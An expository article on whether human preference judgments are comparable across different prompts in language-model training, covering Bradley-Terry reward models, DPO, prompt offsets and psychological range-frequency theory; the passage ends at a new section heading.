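# Are human preference judgments comparable across different prompts when training language models?

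## How preference labels become a reward, and three meanings of "comparable"

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgments of the systems' outputs. For language models, a person usually reads two answers to the same request, called the *prompt*, and picks the better one. Training then makes answers like the preferred ones more likely. The recorded judgment is a *preference label*, whether it is a choice between two answers, a rating, or a thumbs up or down.

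Almost all recorded choices are *same-prompt comparisons*, between two answers to one prompt. Some training methods compare answers to different prompts, or treat ratings of those answers as points on a single scale. These methods assume that the labels are comparable across prompts. "Comparable" can mean at least three things, which are mathematically distinct in training.

### From two answers to a trained model

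*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) traces the method to preference-based reinforcement learning, which two groups introduced independently in 2011. Ordinary reinforcement learning needs a reward function, a formula that turns behaviour into a number, and nobody knows how to write one for "a helpful answer". People can instead demonstrate the task, but they have to be good at it, and they often do not demonstrate the behaviour they would want from a machine. Picking the better of two finished answers is easier than giving a demonstration.

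Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the process into three steps. A developer starts with a language model that already follows instructions. The developer then collects preference labels and uses them to train a *reward model*, which gives a number to any pair of prompt and answer. Finally, the developer uses reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers receive higher numbers. Preference training is now only one part of what developers do to a model after its initial training on text. Lambert also lists instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. Preference training mostly shapes style and other qualities that are hard to quantify, and there is no answer key for checking labels of those qualities.

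Suppose the prompt asks for a pancake recipe. The language model writes two answers, and a judge prefers the first. The prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer form one row of data. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) uses a dialogue dataset from the AI company Anthropic in its experiments. The dataset has 170,000 such rows, each a conversation that ends in two candidate answers, with a label marking the preferred one.

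Turning rows like these into numbers takes an assumption about how choices depend on values. The standard one is the *Bradley-Terry model*, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the answers, $r$ is the score, and $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ is the logistic function. Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A lead of 1 gives the higher-scoring answer a 73% chance, and a lead of 2 gives it 88%. To train the reward model, the developer adjusts $r$ to make the labels in the dataset as probable as possible, which means minimising the average of $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ is the rejected one.

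The psychologist L. L. Thurstone's 1927 model has the same structure but assumes that the momentary error in the judge's impression of each item follows a normal distribution, whereas Bradley-Terry implies that the difference between two items' errors follows a logistic one. The normal and logistic curves are close over most of their range, and in both models the probability of each choice depends only on the difference between the scores.

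The formula can also be read as a description of how annotators choose. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024), every answer has a fixed value, and each annotator adds a personal bias to it and picks the answer with the higher total. A probability of 73% then means that 73% of annotators would pick the better answer. The fixed value corresponds to an answer's *hidden quality*, which is what it is worth to the judge before the surrounding items affect the judgment. The formula holds only under the strong condition that the differences between biases follow the same distribution for every prompt and every pair of answers.

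The last step trains the language model, which in this role goes by the name of *policy*. The developer looks for the policy $\pi$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\big)$$

The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model as it stood before this step, and $\beta$ sets how heavy the penalty is. Without it the policy would wander into text on which the reward model's scores mean little. This problem has an exact solution:

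$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big)$$

The formula multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that grows with its reward, and $Z(x)$ rescales the results to sum to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ directly for a real language model, because it is a sum over every possible answer. Developers therefore approximate the solution step by step, with reinforcement learning algorithms such as proximal policy optimization (PPO).

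Direct preference optimization (DPO) is a shortcut that Rafailov and colleagues found by reading the solution backwards. Solved for the reward, it gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. Put this into the Bradley-Terry formula for two answers to one prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ appears on both sides of the subtraction and vanishes. What remains is a loss that contains only the policy, the reference policy and the labels:

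$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

A developer can minimise this loss directly, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning. With the language model GPT-4 as the judge, DPO's summaries of Reddit posts beat human-written ones about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for PPO at its best setting.

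### The number that same-prompt comparisons leave open

Suppose the two pancake answers score 2 and 1, so the better one wins 73% of the time. If they score 7 and 6 instead, it still wins 73% of the time, and we can't distinguish the two cases, however many labels we collect on that prompt. More generally, we can add a number $c(x)$, called the *prompt offset*, to the scores of all answers to prompt $x$ without changing any choice probability between them. The offset can be different for each prompt.

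The trained policy does not depend on the prompt offset $c(x)$ either. Adding $c(x)$ to the reward multiplies both $\exp(r/\beta)$ and $Z(x)$ by $\exp(c(x)/\beta)$, so the factor cancels. Suppose a reference policy gives the better pancake answer 20% of the time and the worse one 80%, with $\beta = 0.5$. Training on scores of 2 and 1 raises the better answer's probability to about 65%, and so does training on scores of 7 and 6. Rafailov and colleagues treat reward functions as equivalent if they differ only by a function of the prompt, and prove that equivalent reward functions lead to the same preferences and the same optimal policy. DPO relies on this equivalence, because the term $\beta \log Z(x)$ that drops out of its derivation is a prompt offset.

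In practice, a badly chosen offset can make the training signal in PPO noisy and the learning unstable, so earlier projects shifted the rewards to average zero on each prompt or subtracted the score of a human-written answer. These conventions fix the offset but contain no information about quality. DPO's implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, also has an offset fixed by convention. If all answers to a prompt were equally good, the optimal policy would be identical to the reference policy, and the implicit reward would be zero for every answer, whether they were all superb or all useless.

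Offsets also occur in real reward models. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) describes a test in which Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B, a public reward model, scored identical answers under pairs of prompts that differed only in a demographic detail. The scores were systematically higher when the prompt indicated a white or a male person. The constant part of that difference has no effect in GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares answers only within one prompt. However, if a developer pooled all users' conversations and kept the highest-scoring answers as training data, it would favor answers to the prompts that indicated a white or a male person.

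### Order, difference and level

Labels, or the scores that a model learns from them, can be comparable in three ways. They have *order comparability* if they rank the answers to each prompt correctly. They have *difference comparability* if they measure the gaps between answers in the same unit for every prompt, so that a gap of 1 means as much on one prompt as on another. They have *level comparability* if they also place the answers to all prompts on a single scale with the same zero.

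The table covers the pancake request and a medical question, such as whether a common painkiller is safe with blood pressure tablets. Each prompt has a better and a worse answer. The second column shows the answers' hidden qualities, and the remaining columns show three sets of scores that a reward model might give.

| Answer | Hidden quality | Right order only | Right order and gaps | Right levels as well |
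|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe, better | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| Recipe, worse | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Medical, better | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Medical, worse | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A developer using the scores in the "right order only" column would pick the better answer to each prompt but would believe that the choice of recipe matters three times as much as the choice of medical answer, when it matters half as much. The next column corrects the gaps but wrongly puts the better medical answer (2) above the better recipe (1). Only the last column shows that even the worse recipe serves its prompt better than the better medical answer serves its own.

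How much comparability a developer needs depends on how the reward is used. Sampling several answers to one prompt and returning the best requires only the correct order. Policy training also requires comparable gaps, because the optimal policy depends on the exponential of the gap. If units differed across prompts, training would push the policy too far on some prompts and not far enough on others. Developers need comparable levels to keep the best 30% of a mixed pool of answers or to set one threshold below which no answer is acceptable.

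Same-prompt comparisons measure the gaps between scores only if the judges are equally noisy on every prompt. The Bradley-Terry formula converts choice percentages into score differences, but the unit of those differences is the spread of the judges' noise. If judgments of medical answers are twice as noisy as judgments of recipes, the medical gap of 2 in the table produces a 73% majority, the same as the recipe gap of 1. The percentages alone therefore can't distinguish a small gap with steady judges from a large gap with noisy ones.

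One trained model can also be better than another at ordering answers to the same prompt but worse at comparing their level across prompts. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026), in *Poolwise*, trained matched reward models on HelpSteer, a dataset in which annotators rated the helpfulness of single answers from 0 to 4. One version learned each prompt's average rating and the gaps around it, and another learned only the gaps. At 1.7 billion parameters, the gaps-only version was slightly better at ranking two answers to the same prompt, with 76.1% correct against 75.3%. Each version then selected the top 30% of all answers to 1,123 new prompts, and the gaps-only version did worse by 0.118 rating points. That difference is not large on a scale of 0 to 4, but the gaps-only version did worse in all five pairs of training runs.

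### What "better" means when the prompts differ

Level comparability presupposes that there is a fact about whether the recipe or the medical answer is better, which depends on what "better" means. A flawless recipe serves its prompt better than a correct medical answer that leaves out a warning serves its own. The medical answer may well still be worth more to the person who asked. If the judge goes by which text is more pleasant to read, either could win for reasons unrelated to its subject. An instruction to "choose the better answer" permits all of these readings, and a judge could drift from one to another within an hour.

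The ambiguity does less harm within one prompt. The user's need is the same for both answers, so the one that serves the prompt better is normally also worth more to the user, though the other can still be more pleasant. Across prompts, the stakes differ too. A judge who weighs stakes will score the medical answers higher or lower as a group and will probably also widen the gap between them, so the choice of meaning affects both the scores and the differences between them.

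For training a policy, service to the prompt is the most useful of these meanings. A language model does not choose its prompts and cannot answer a medical question when asked for a recipe, so training cannot increase the value that comes from the prompt itself. A *cross-prompt comparison* is therefore a choice between answers to two different prompts, judged by how well each answer serves its own prompt. A labelling guideline would still have to specify whether an honest partial answer to a question that nobody can fully answer counts as the best possible service or only as partial service.

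The choice can largely determine how a reward model scores refusals, even when it affects few labels. *WildReward* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) derived 186,000 labels from real chatbot conversations by classifying how satisfied the user's next message sounded. Users often reacted badly when a model had rightly refused a request, so the researchers used a language model to find and correct such cases. It changed about 572 labels, roughly 0.3% of the total. Without this correction, the smaller of their reward models fell from 90.4% to 28.5% accuracy on test items where refusing was the right answer, while its accuracy on harmless requests rose from 72% to 97%.

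It is unclear whether human ratings contain a stable prompt level. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski attribute 26% of the variation in helpfulness ratings to differences between prompts in HelpSteer, but about zero in its successor, HelpSteer2. The two datasets used different raters, rating procedures and sources of answers, and we can't tell from this comparison which of these differences is responsible.

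### How a reward model scores across prompts anyway

A reward model trained only on same-prompt comparisons still gives numerical scores to both the recipe and the medical answer, and anyone can compare those scores. What determines the level of each score?

In older uses of the Bradley-Terry model, each competitor has its own score, estimated from its many matches. Sun and colleagues give the example of a public arena that ranked 130 chatbots from 1.7 million comparisons, with more than 26,000 matches per chatbot on average. In preference data for training, each answer typically appears in a single comparison, so $N$ answers come with only $N/2$ comparisons, far too few to estimate $N$ separate scores. The reward model instead computes the score from an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the prompt and answer together. *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026), a review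 of the method, explains that one shared function covers all prompt-answer pairs and yields predictions for pairs that nobody has compared. The network gives similar numbers to similar texts, so the offset of a given prompt comes from extrapolation that no label has been used to check. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, therefore cautions that a reward model is "a proxy trained from comparisons, not an absolute measurement device".

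The extrapolation is far from random. In *Expected Reward Prediction, with Applications to Model Routing*, Hasanaliyev, Alberti and colleagues (2026) took 4,000 prompts, sampled 32 answers per prompt from each of five language models, and averaged the scores that Bradley-Terry reward models gave them. They then tried to predict the average from the prompt alone with a simple linear formula. For one of the reward models, the formula explained between 46% and 59% of the variation on new prompts. It would have explained much less if the offsets were arbitrary noise. The researchers speculate that because a reward model is trained on many prompts with only a few answers to each, a single scale may be the easiest way to generalise over them. Predictable averages can still be wrong. If a reward model gave every medical answer five points too many, the formula would easily predict the excess from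 the prompt.

The selection experiments of Modrzejewski and Radzikowski come closer to testing whether the levels are right. They used each of six published reward models to select the top 30% of answers from a pool of 378 HelpSteer prompts with four rated answers each. The selected answers had average human ratings of 3.20 to 3.33, compared with 2.83 for random selection and 3.73 for selection by the human ratings themselves. The researchers then removed the levels by subtracting from each score the average score of other answers to the same prompt. This kept every within-prompt ranking the same but lowered the average rating of the selected answers by 0.07 to 0.33 points. The drop was no smaller for the three models trained only on pairs. So the offset carries some information about quality, even though training on pairs leaves it undetermined. It also reflects much besides quality. On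 HelpSteer2, human ratings hardly vary between prompts, yet differences between prompts made up 34% to 64% of the variation in the six models' scores.

There is some evidence that training on absolute labels gives better levels. Peng and colleagues tested whether reward models score answers that pleased their users above answers that did not, across 948 unrelated conversations. Their own model, trained on satisfaction labels, did clearly better than models trained on pairs. But the test labels came from the same source as its training labels and were produced in much the same way. On the HelpSteer pool, the selection made by the larger version of their model had an average rating of 3.24, within the range of the other six models.

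A further difficulty is that a reward model can separate preferred from rejected answers largely by properties of the answers, whatever the prompt. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports this for QRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model with strong benchmark results. The researchers computed the gap between the model's scores for preferred and rejected answers in its training data, then replaced each prompt with random other prompts from the same data. The gaps stayed centred on their original values.

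Nothing in the training objective prevents this. There are far more possible answers than rows in any dataset, so almost every row has its own pair of answers, and the loss falls whenever the reward gap within a pair widens, whether or not the prompt has anything to do with it. Mao and colleagues therefore split the reward into a *prompt-free* part, which depends on the answer alone, and a prompt-related part. To estimate the prompt-free gap between two answers, they look for the number that, when subtracted from the model's gap, leaves the two answers even on average over the prompts that might have produced them.

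They also built datasets that encourage a model to learn the shortcut. In one, the longer answer was preferred in 80% of pairs. A small reward model with ordinary training soon strongly favored longer answers, and averaged 50.6% on RewardBench, a standard test of whether reward models rank answers correctly. When the researchers trained first on pairs with a small prompt-free gap, the average rose to 55.8%. In another dataset, they added prompts with instructions to give the shortest or longest possible answer, and reversed the original preference to match. Ordinary training on the mixture gave 46.4%, worse than the 52.0% from the original data alone, because the model learned from the length of the answers but not from the instruction that explained the preference. The researchers acknowledge that splitting the reward into two parts that add up is an assumption, and it may not fit every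 reward model.

Reward models do respond to prompts. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski attached random wrong prompts to answers, the scores dropped by 1.1 to 3.7 standard deviations in five models of about the same size. This is consistent with the result on gaps if a wrong prompt lowers both answers' scores by a similar amount, because a test on gaps cannot detect a change that both scores share. A reward model can then give a low score to an answer about pancakes under a medical question, and still choose between two medical answers by their length or polish. Across prompts, such a model's scores would partly measure how pleasant the text is to read.

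People could in principle supply the information that same-prompt comparisons leave out. If a judge chooses between the recipe and the medical answer, the difference between the two scores includes the difference between the two offsets, so the label gives some information about it. Rating both answers on one scale would do the same. But the Bradley-Terry formula has no term for what the judge read earlier. If three poor recipes in a row make a mediocre fourth one look good, the label reflects that impression, and the reward model learns it as part of the recipe's quality. Research on human judgment would lead one to expect that people's judgments of answers to different prompts shift systematically with the items around them. The questions are whether this happens, how it affects the trained model, and which ways of asking reduce it.

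## Range-frequency theory: judgment by position in a range and by rank

Range-frequency theory describes how people rate things on a scale. The psychologist Allen Parducci developed it in the 1960s to explain why people rate the same item differently depending on the other items they see. In the classic example, described in the thesis chapter *Context-dependent categorization*, the smaller the squares people have just seen, the more likely they are to call a medium square large.

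In the theory, a judge compares each item with a *context set*, made up of the seen or remembered items that serve as its background. The rating depends on the item's position between the lowest and highest members of the set and on its rank within the set.

### The formula and a worked example

Suppose the context set has $N$ items, and $s$ is the hidden quality of the item in question. Then

$$R = \frac{s - s_{\min}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}, \qquad F = \frac{\text{rank} - 1}{N - 1}, \qquad J = wR + (1-w)F$$

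$R$ is the *range value*, the item's position between the worst and best members of the set, as a fraction of the distance between them. $F$ is the *frequency value*, the item's relative rank counted from the worst upwards. The judgment $J$ is a weighted average of the two, with a weight $w$ between 0 and 1. The rating is a linear conversion of $J$, so on a five-point scale it is $1 + 4J$.

If $w$ were 1, equal steps in quality would always get equal steps on the scale. If $w$ were 0, the judge would use every point on the scale equally often, however the items were spread. Decision by sampling, a later theory, uses only the rank. When items are evenly spaced, $R$ and $F$ are the same, so researchers need uneven sets to tell them apart. *Contextual effects in salary satisfaction* (Birnbaum and Rouvere, 2023) cites a review of studies in which the two usually had about equal weight, or a $w$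 of about 0.5.

If five answers have hidden qualities of 1, 2, 3, 6 and 9, the answer of quality 6 lies five eighths of the way up the range, so $R$ is 0.625, and it ranks fourth from the bottom, so $F$ is 0.75. With $w$ at 0.5, $J$ is 0.6875 and the rating is 3.75. In a set with qualities of 3, 6, 7, 8 and 9, an equally good answer lies halfway up the range but ranks second from the bottom, so $R$ is 0.5, $F$ is 0.25, and the rating drops to 2.5.

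| Hidden quality | Rating in the set 1, 2, 3, 6, 9 | Rating in the set 3, 6, 7, 8, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | |
| 2 | 1.75 | |
| 3 | 2.50 | 1.00 |
| 6 | 3.75 | 2.50 |
| 7 | | 3.33 |
| 8 | | 4.17 |
| 9 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

The answer of quality 7 in the second set gets a rating of 3.33, while the answer of quality 6 in the first set gets 3.75, so the worse answer has the higher rating. This reversal occurs for any weight $w$ below about 0.86.

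### Experiments with money, squares and salaries

Parducci's *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment* describes a 1968 experiment in which people won small sums of money and rated how satisfying each one was, from 1 (very dissatisfying) to 7 (very satisfying). On each trial they turned over one of three cards. All three had the same value, so the experimenter controlled how much they won. One group won between 1 and 21 cents per trial, mostly sums near the top of that range. Another group won between 7 and 27 cents, mostly sums near the bottom. Both groups won 14 cents per trial on average, but the first group's ratings averaged 4.5 and the second group's 3.4. None of the 30 people in the second group had an average rating as high as 4.5.

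With $w$ at 0.5, the theory predicts averages of 4.5 and 3.5. The prediction comes from averaging the formula over the whole context set. Frequency values always average one half, whatever the items are, so only the range values can move the overall average:

$$\bar J = \tfrac{1}{2} + w\,\frac{\bar s - \text{midpoint}}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}}$$

The average win of 14 cents is above the 11-cent midpoint of the first group's range and below the 17-cent midpoint of the second group's range.

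For a single middling item, the theory predicts the opposite. When most of the other items are large, a middling one outranks fewer of them and should get a lower rating. Parducci lists ten comparisons from published data, covering sums of money, sizes of squares, numbers of dots, sweetness, numerals and photographs of faces. In all ten, when items bunched near the top of the range, the overall average rating was higher and an item near the middle was rated lower. The middle item's rating shifted by 11% to 42% of the scale's length, with a median of about 20%, or 0.8 points on a five-point scale. These shifts are large, though Parducci was an author of nine of the ten data sets.

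Birnbaum and Rouvere tested the theory against five rivals. The oldest is Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory, in which people compare each item with a weighted average of everything relevant they have encountered. The researchers showed people online a list of 22 salaries paid to equally qualified colleagues and asked them to rate on a seven-point scale how happy they would be with each salary. The list had two versions. Seven salaries, from $40,000 to $52,000, appeared in both, and the other fifteen were clustered in different places. A salary of $46,000 was ninth from the bottom in one version and fourteenth in the other, even though the second version had a slightly higher average.

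People rated $46,000 significantly higher in the second version, as expected from its rank. If they had compared salaries with the average, it should have looked no better there. The two curves relating ratings to salaries crossed near $44,000 and again near $48,000, where range-frequency theory predicted. Four of the rival theories cannot produce a double crossing. Decision by sampling can, but it does not explain a further experiment, in which moving the lowest and highest salaries changed both the height and the steepness of the curves. Only range-frequency theory accounted for all the results.

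The evidence from the first experiment is weaker than its neat curves make it look. Birnbaum and Rouvere left 104 of the 325 participants out of the main analysis because their ratings followed unusual patterns, such as the same rating for every salary. They excluded 64 people from one version and 40 from the other, which may have made the two groups less alike. Many of the excluded people seem to have judged the salaries against their own standard. Some commented that nobody could live on such pay, and others that all of the salaries were unbelievably high.

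The size of context effects also depends on the procedure. Judges give more weight to the range value when the presentation draws attention to the best and worst items, and more to rank when it draws attention to how the items are spaced. Parducci and Douglas Wedell found in 1986 that uneven sets shift ratings less when the scale has more points, and more when the set has more distinct items. With few distinct items and many points, a judge would have to give identical items different ratings to use every point equally often, and people are reluctant to do that.

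A continuous line is the finest possible rating scale, and the unpublished evidence on it conflicts. Marks on a 200-millimetre line showed no context effects when people judged the seriousness of crimes and the likableness of vegetables. In another experiment, marks on a line for the sweetness of sugar solutions shifted with context about as much as ratings on a nine-point scale had. A finer scale therefore does not reliably remove context effects.

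### Pay, prices, grades and rule-breaking

*Being paid relatively well most of the time*, a 2016 study of satisfaction with payments, tests whether satisfaction depends on a payment's position in the range as well as its rank. If rank alone mattered, average satisfaction would be the same whether most payments were near the top of the range or near the bottom. People were more satisfied when most were near the top, so the range matters too. The study also lists applications of the theory to judgments people make outside the laboratory, including judgments of tips, wages and personality.

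*How many calories were in those hamburgers again?* reports earlier findings that people's judgments of how expensive a product is, or how long a queue is, also depend on the distribution of values they have in mind at the time. *Do Student Evaluations of University Reflect Inaccurate Beliefs or Actual Experience?* uses the theory to model students' satisfaction with aspects of their courses, such as how long they wait for feedback. A student who waits two weeks may be content or annoyed, depending on how long they think other students wait.

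Grading students is closer to rating a language model's answers. Mellers and Birnbaum (1983) asked people to evaluate the overall performance of hypothetical students from one or two exam scores, and varied the distribution of the scores. Graders in this task see exact numbers but still have to decide what counts as good. People who rate chatbot answers have no such numbers, so they may depend more on comparison.

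People also widen a category when its members become rare. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people a series of items and reduced the share that belonged to a category. People began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and to judge innocuous requests unethical when unethical requests became rare. Labellers who flag harmful answers do a similar task. If a model improved until harmful answers were rare, they might start to flag harmless ones, and the measured rate of harm would fall by less than the true rate.

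It is unclear how general the effect is. *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, a 2025 conference paper, notes that the effect persists even when researchers instruct or pay people to suppress it, but that other findings suggest it depends on the social context. If instructions don't remove the effect, asking for constant standards in the labelling guidelines is unlikely to be enough.

### Predictions for preference labels

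Order comparability holds within one context set. A better answer always has a higher range value and a higher rank than a worse one, so the formula gives it a higher rating for any $w$. The context therefore cannot reverse the order of two answers, although random error still can if they are similar in quality.

Level comparability fails if different prompts have different context sets. Adding 10 to the hidden quality of every answer in a set changes none of the range values or ranks, so every rating stays the same. If every prompt had a separate context set, the ratings would therefore contain no information about the prompt offset, which same-prompt comparisons also cannot determine. Doubling all the qualities in a set would also leave the ratings unchanged, so they would not determine the unit either.

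The loss would be hard to notice, because prompts would still differ in their average ratings. In the table above, the second set is better than the first, and its average rating is higher, at 3.2 compared with 2.8. If the quality of every answer in the second set were 3 points lower, at 0, 3, 4, 5 and 6, the set's average quality would fall from 6.6 to 3.6, below the first set's 4.2, but its average rating would still be 3.2. The average rating reflects whether the answers bunch near the top or the bottom of their own range. So the finding that prompts account for 26% of the variation in HelpSteer's ratings does not by itself show that the raters placed those prompts on one scale.

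Parducci makes the same point about pleasure. Within one context, people get more pleasure from the outcomes they would choose. But they may prefer every outcome in one context to every outcome in another and still get more pleasure on average from the second context.

Differences change too. For two answers $a$ and $b$ in the same context set,

$$J_b - J_a = w\,\frac{s_b - s_a}{s_{\max} - s_{\min}} + (1-w)\,\frac{\text{rank}_b - \text{rank}_a}{N-1}$$

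The rating gap between two answers widens when the range is narrower, because the first denominator is smaller, and when more answers lie between them. Answers with qualities of 6 and 9 are 1.25 rating points apart in the first set and 2.5 points apart in the second, where the range is narrower and two other answers lie between them. Crowding also distorts gaps within a single set. In the second set, ratings rise by 1.5 points between qualities 3 and 6 but by 2.5 points between 6 and 9, an equal difference in quality. Using the same context set throughout would therefore not guarantee difference comparability.

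One outstanding item can lower the ratings of all the others. Parducci calculates the effect for the group that won 1 to 21 cents. If half of their 21-cent wins had been 30 cents instead, the players would have earned more, but the theory predicts that their average satisfaction would have dropped from 4.5 to 4.0. Similarly, if the best answer in the second set of the example improves from 9 to 15, the average rating falls from 3.2 to 2.8, although no answer has become worse. A developer who adds a much stronger model to a rating session should expect lower ratings for the other models' answers, and could mistake the drop for a decline in their quality.

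### Whether each kind of prompt has its own context set

All of the cross-prompt predictions depend on the premise that each kind of prompt has its own context set, so the judge compares recipes with recipes and medical answers with medical answers. If most recipes the judge has seen are poor and most medical answers are good, a recipe of quality 6 can get a higher rating than a medical answer of quality 7.

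If the judge instead compares each answer with the answers to all prompts, the same rising curve converts quality into ratings for every prompt, so the better answer always gets the higher rating. For example, when the ten answers from the two sets in the table are pooled and tied answers get their average rank, quality 6 gets a rating of 3.25 and quality 7 gets 3.83. The pooled ratings still distort the gaps in quality between answers.

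A judge could also fall between these extremes. If the rating were a weighted average of the separate and pooled judgments, the reversal in the example would disappear once the pooled judgment had more than about 42% of the weight. Partial separation may thus distort the rating levels without reversing the order of two given answers.

The premise cannot hold in its most literal form, in which each prompt's context set contains only the answers to that prompt. If it did, the two answers to a prompt would always get a 1 and a 5, even if both were superb or both were useless. The ratings in HelpSteer also rule this out. They averaged 2.83 on the scale from 0 to 4 in the pool that Modrzejewski and Radzikowski used. If the four answers to each prompt were the whole context set, with $w$ at 0.5 and some difference in quality between the answers, the average could not exceed 2.5. Raters must have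 been drawing on something beyond the answers to the prompt they were rating.

Some evidence supports the looser version, in which context sets belong to kinds of items. People usually rate a drink lower after tasting very good ones. This contrast was much weaker when experimenters told people that the earlier drinks belonged to a different category, and the same was true for birds. People rated the same drinks and birds either way, so the category label alone weakened the contrast.

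Timing can also separate contexts. In *Adjustment to a Shifted Set of Stimuli*, Haubensak had people judge either the larger or the smaller half of a series of 16 squares, and then the whole series. The results indicated that the period in which a square appears can serve as a cue to its context. A labeller who rates a hundred recipes in the morning and a hundred medical answers in the afternoon might therefore form a separate standard for each, even if nobody describes the two batches as separate tasks.

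In *All set! Set effects on subjective ratings of various stimulus attributes*, Wagemans, Damiano and Van Geert (2025) had 1,839 people rate 810 images, either in blocks of a single category or in mixed blocks, and found that the surrounding set affected the ratings. This suggests that a developer organising a labelling session could get different ratings for the same answers depending on whether the prompts are sorted by topic or shuffled.

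People may be more likely to apply a shared standard to chatbot answers than to drinks or birds. A recipe and a medical answer are both texts, often from the same model, and may appear on the same screen with the same rating buttons and guidelines. Someone who sees them in random order has little reason to keep two scales. But the instruction to judge how well each answer serves its own prompt could lead the judge to use one standard for recipes and another for medical answers.

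People also bring their own context sets to a judgment. Among the full-time workers in the salary study, those who earned more than $52,000 rated the listed salaries lower than those who earned less. Birnbaum and Rouvere used the theory to estimate the range that each income group had in mind, which was about $27,000 to $58,000 for people who earned under $40,000 and about $39,000 to $69,000 for those who earned $85,000 or more. By the same reasoning, a doctor and a layperson could rate a medical answer differently even if they agreed on which of two answers was better. If a developer assigns medical prompts to doctors and recipes to everyone else, differences between the raters will affect how ratings compare across the prompts.

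A new context set may take only a few items to form. Zhang, Kemp and Grace (2026), in *Early impressions count*, asked 27 people to sort 30 numbers into five ordered categories and repeated this with nine different distributions. The average of the numbers in each category was generally similar after five, ten and thirty trials. Participants knew when the distribution changed and could see running averages for their categories, which must have made the task easier than forming a standard for prose. Still, if ten items are enough, the first ten or so medical answers in a session could set the standard for the rest.

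### Objections to the theory

Researchers usually can't observe the context set, which makes the theory hard to refute. When ratings don't match the items on the list, a defender can suppose that people remembered or imagined others. In one simulated gambling game, wins went up to $200 and losses only to $100. Players called the largest loss "moderately dissatisfying", as if they were comparing it with a $200 loss that never occurred. That explanation may well be right, but it lets the researcher choose the context set after seeing the data. Birnbaum and Rouvere estimated the ranges for the income groups from the same ratings the ranges were meant to explain, and they warn against extrapolating them beyond the salaries in the study. The evidence for the theory is stronger when an experimenter changes the set and predicts the change in ratings beforehand, as in the study's two versions of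 the list.

Petrov (2011), in *Category rating is based on prototypes and not instances*, varied which items were frequent and whether people received feedback on their ratings. The context effects on a seven-point scale reversed direction depending on the feedback. The range-frequency formula has no term for feedback, so it cannot produce this reversal unless the context set or the weight also changes. This matters for labelling because feedback is an obvious way to train new raters. Anyone correcting the labels would need to know the direction of the distortion, and the formula might give the wrong one for raters who had received feedback.

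Zhang and colleagues also object that if the formula described how people make judgments, people would have to remember many items before they could rate any. They doubt that anyone does this, and point to evidence that people remember summaries, such as the average and the range, more readily than single items. This objection matters less if the formula is only meant to predict ratings. But if people judge by summaries or typical examples, their ratings could differ from the formula's predictions where nobody has tested it, for instance with only two or three answers per prompt.

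Research on memory also challenges the theory. *How many calories were in those hamburgers again?* examined values that people recalled later. The results fitted a rival model, in which comparisons distort the remembered value itself, depending on how densely other items lie around it. A rater who compares a new answer with one from the previous day may therefore be relying on a memory that the earlier session has already distorted.

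E. C. Poulton and Norman Anderson saw context effects mainly as a fault of method that researchers can and should avoid, though they recommended different procedures. Parducci regarded the effects as part of judgment itself, since a word like "large" or "good" has to be relative to something. If Poulton and Anderson were right, a better rating procedure could recover the hidden quality directly, but if Parducci was right, the developer has to control the context or estimate its effect.

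An experiment on colours suggests that context can change people's impression of an item, as well as how they use the words or numbers on a scale. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation*, a 2025 conference abstract, reports that changing the frequency of blue items shifted what people called blue. Both range-frequency theory and a rival account, in which people keep adjusting the boundary between categories, could predict this shift. The researchers then asked people to judge how similar the colours were, without naming any category, and these judgments also depended on which colours were common. If answers to prompts behave like colours, some distortion would remain even if people chose directly between a recipe and a medical answer instead of rating each on a scale.

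## Decision by sampling: value as rank among remembered examples

Neil Stewart, Nick Chater and Gordon Brown proposed decision by sampling in 2006 to explain choices about money, risk and delay. In their theory, an item's value is its rank among a few examples that the person has in mind, and its position between the worst and best examples has no separate effect. The theory describes how a judge puts together the context set and works out a rank, whereas range-frequency theory only predicts ratings from a given set.

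### From a remembered sample to a value

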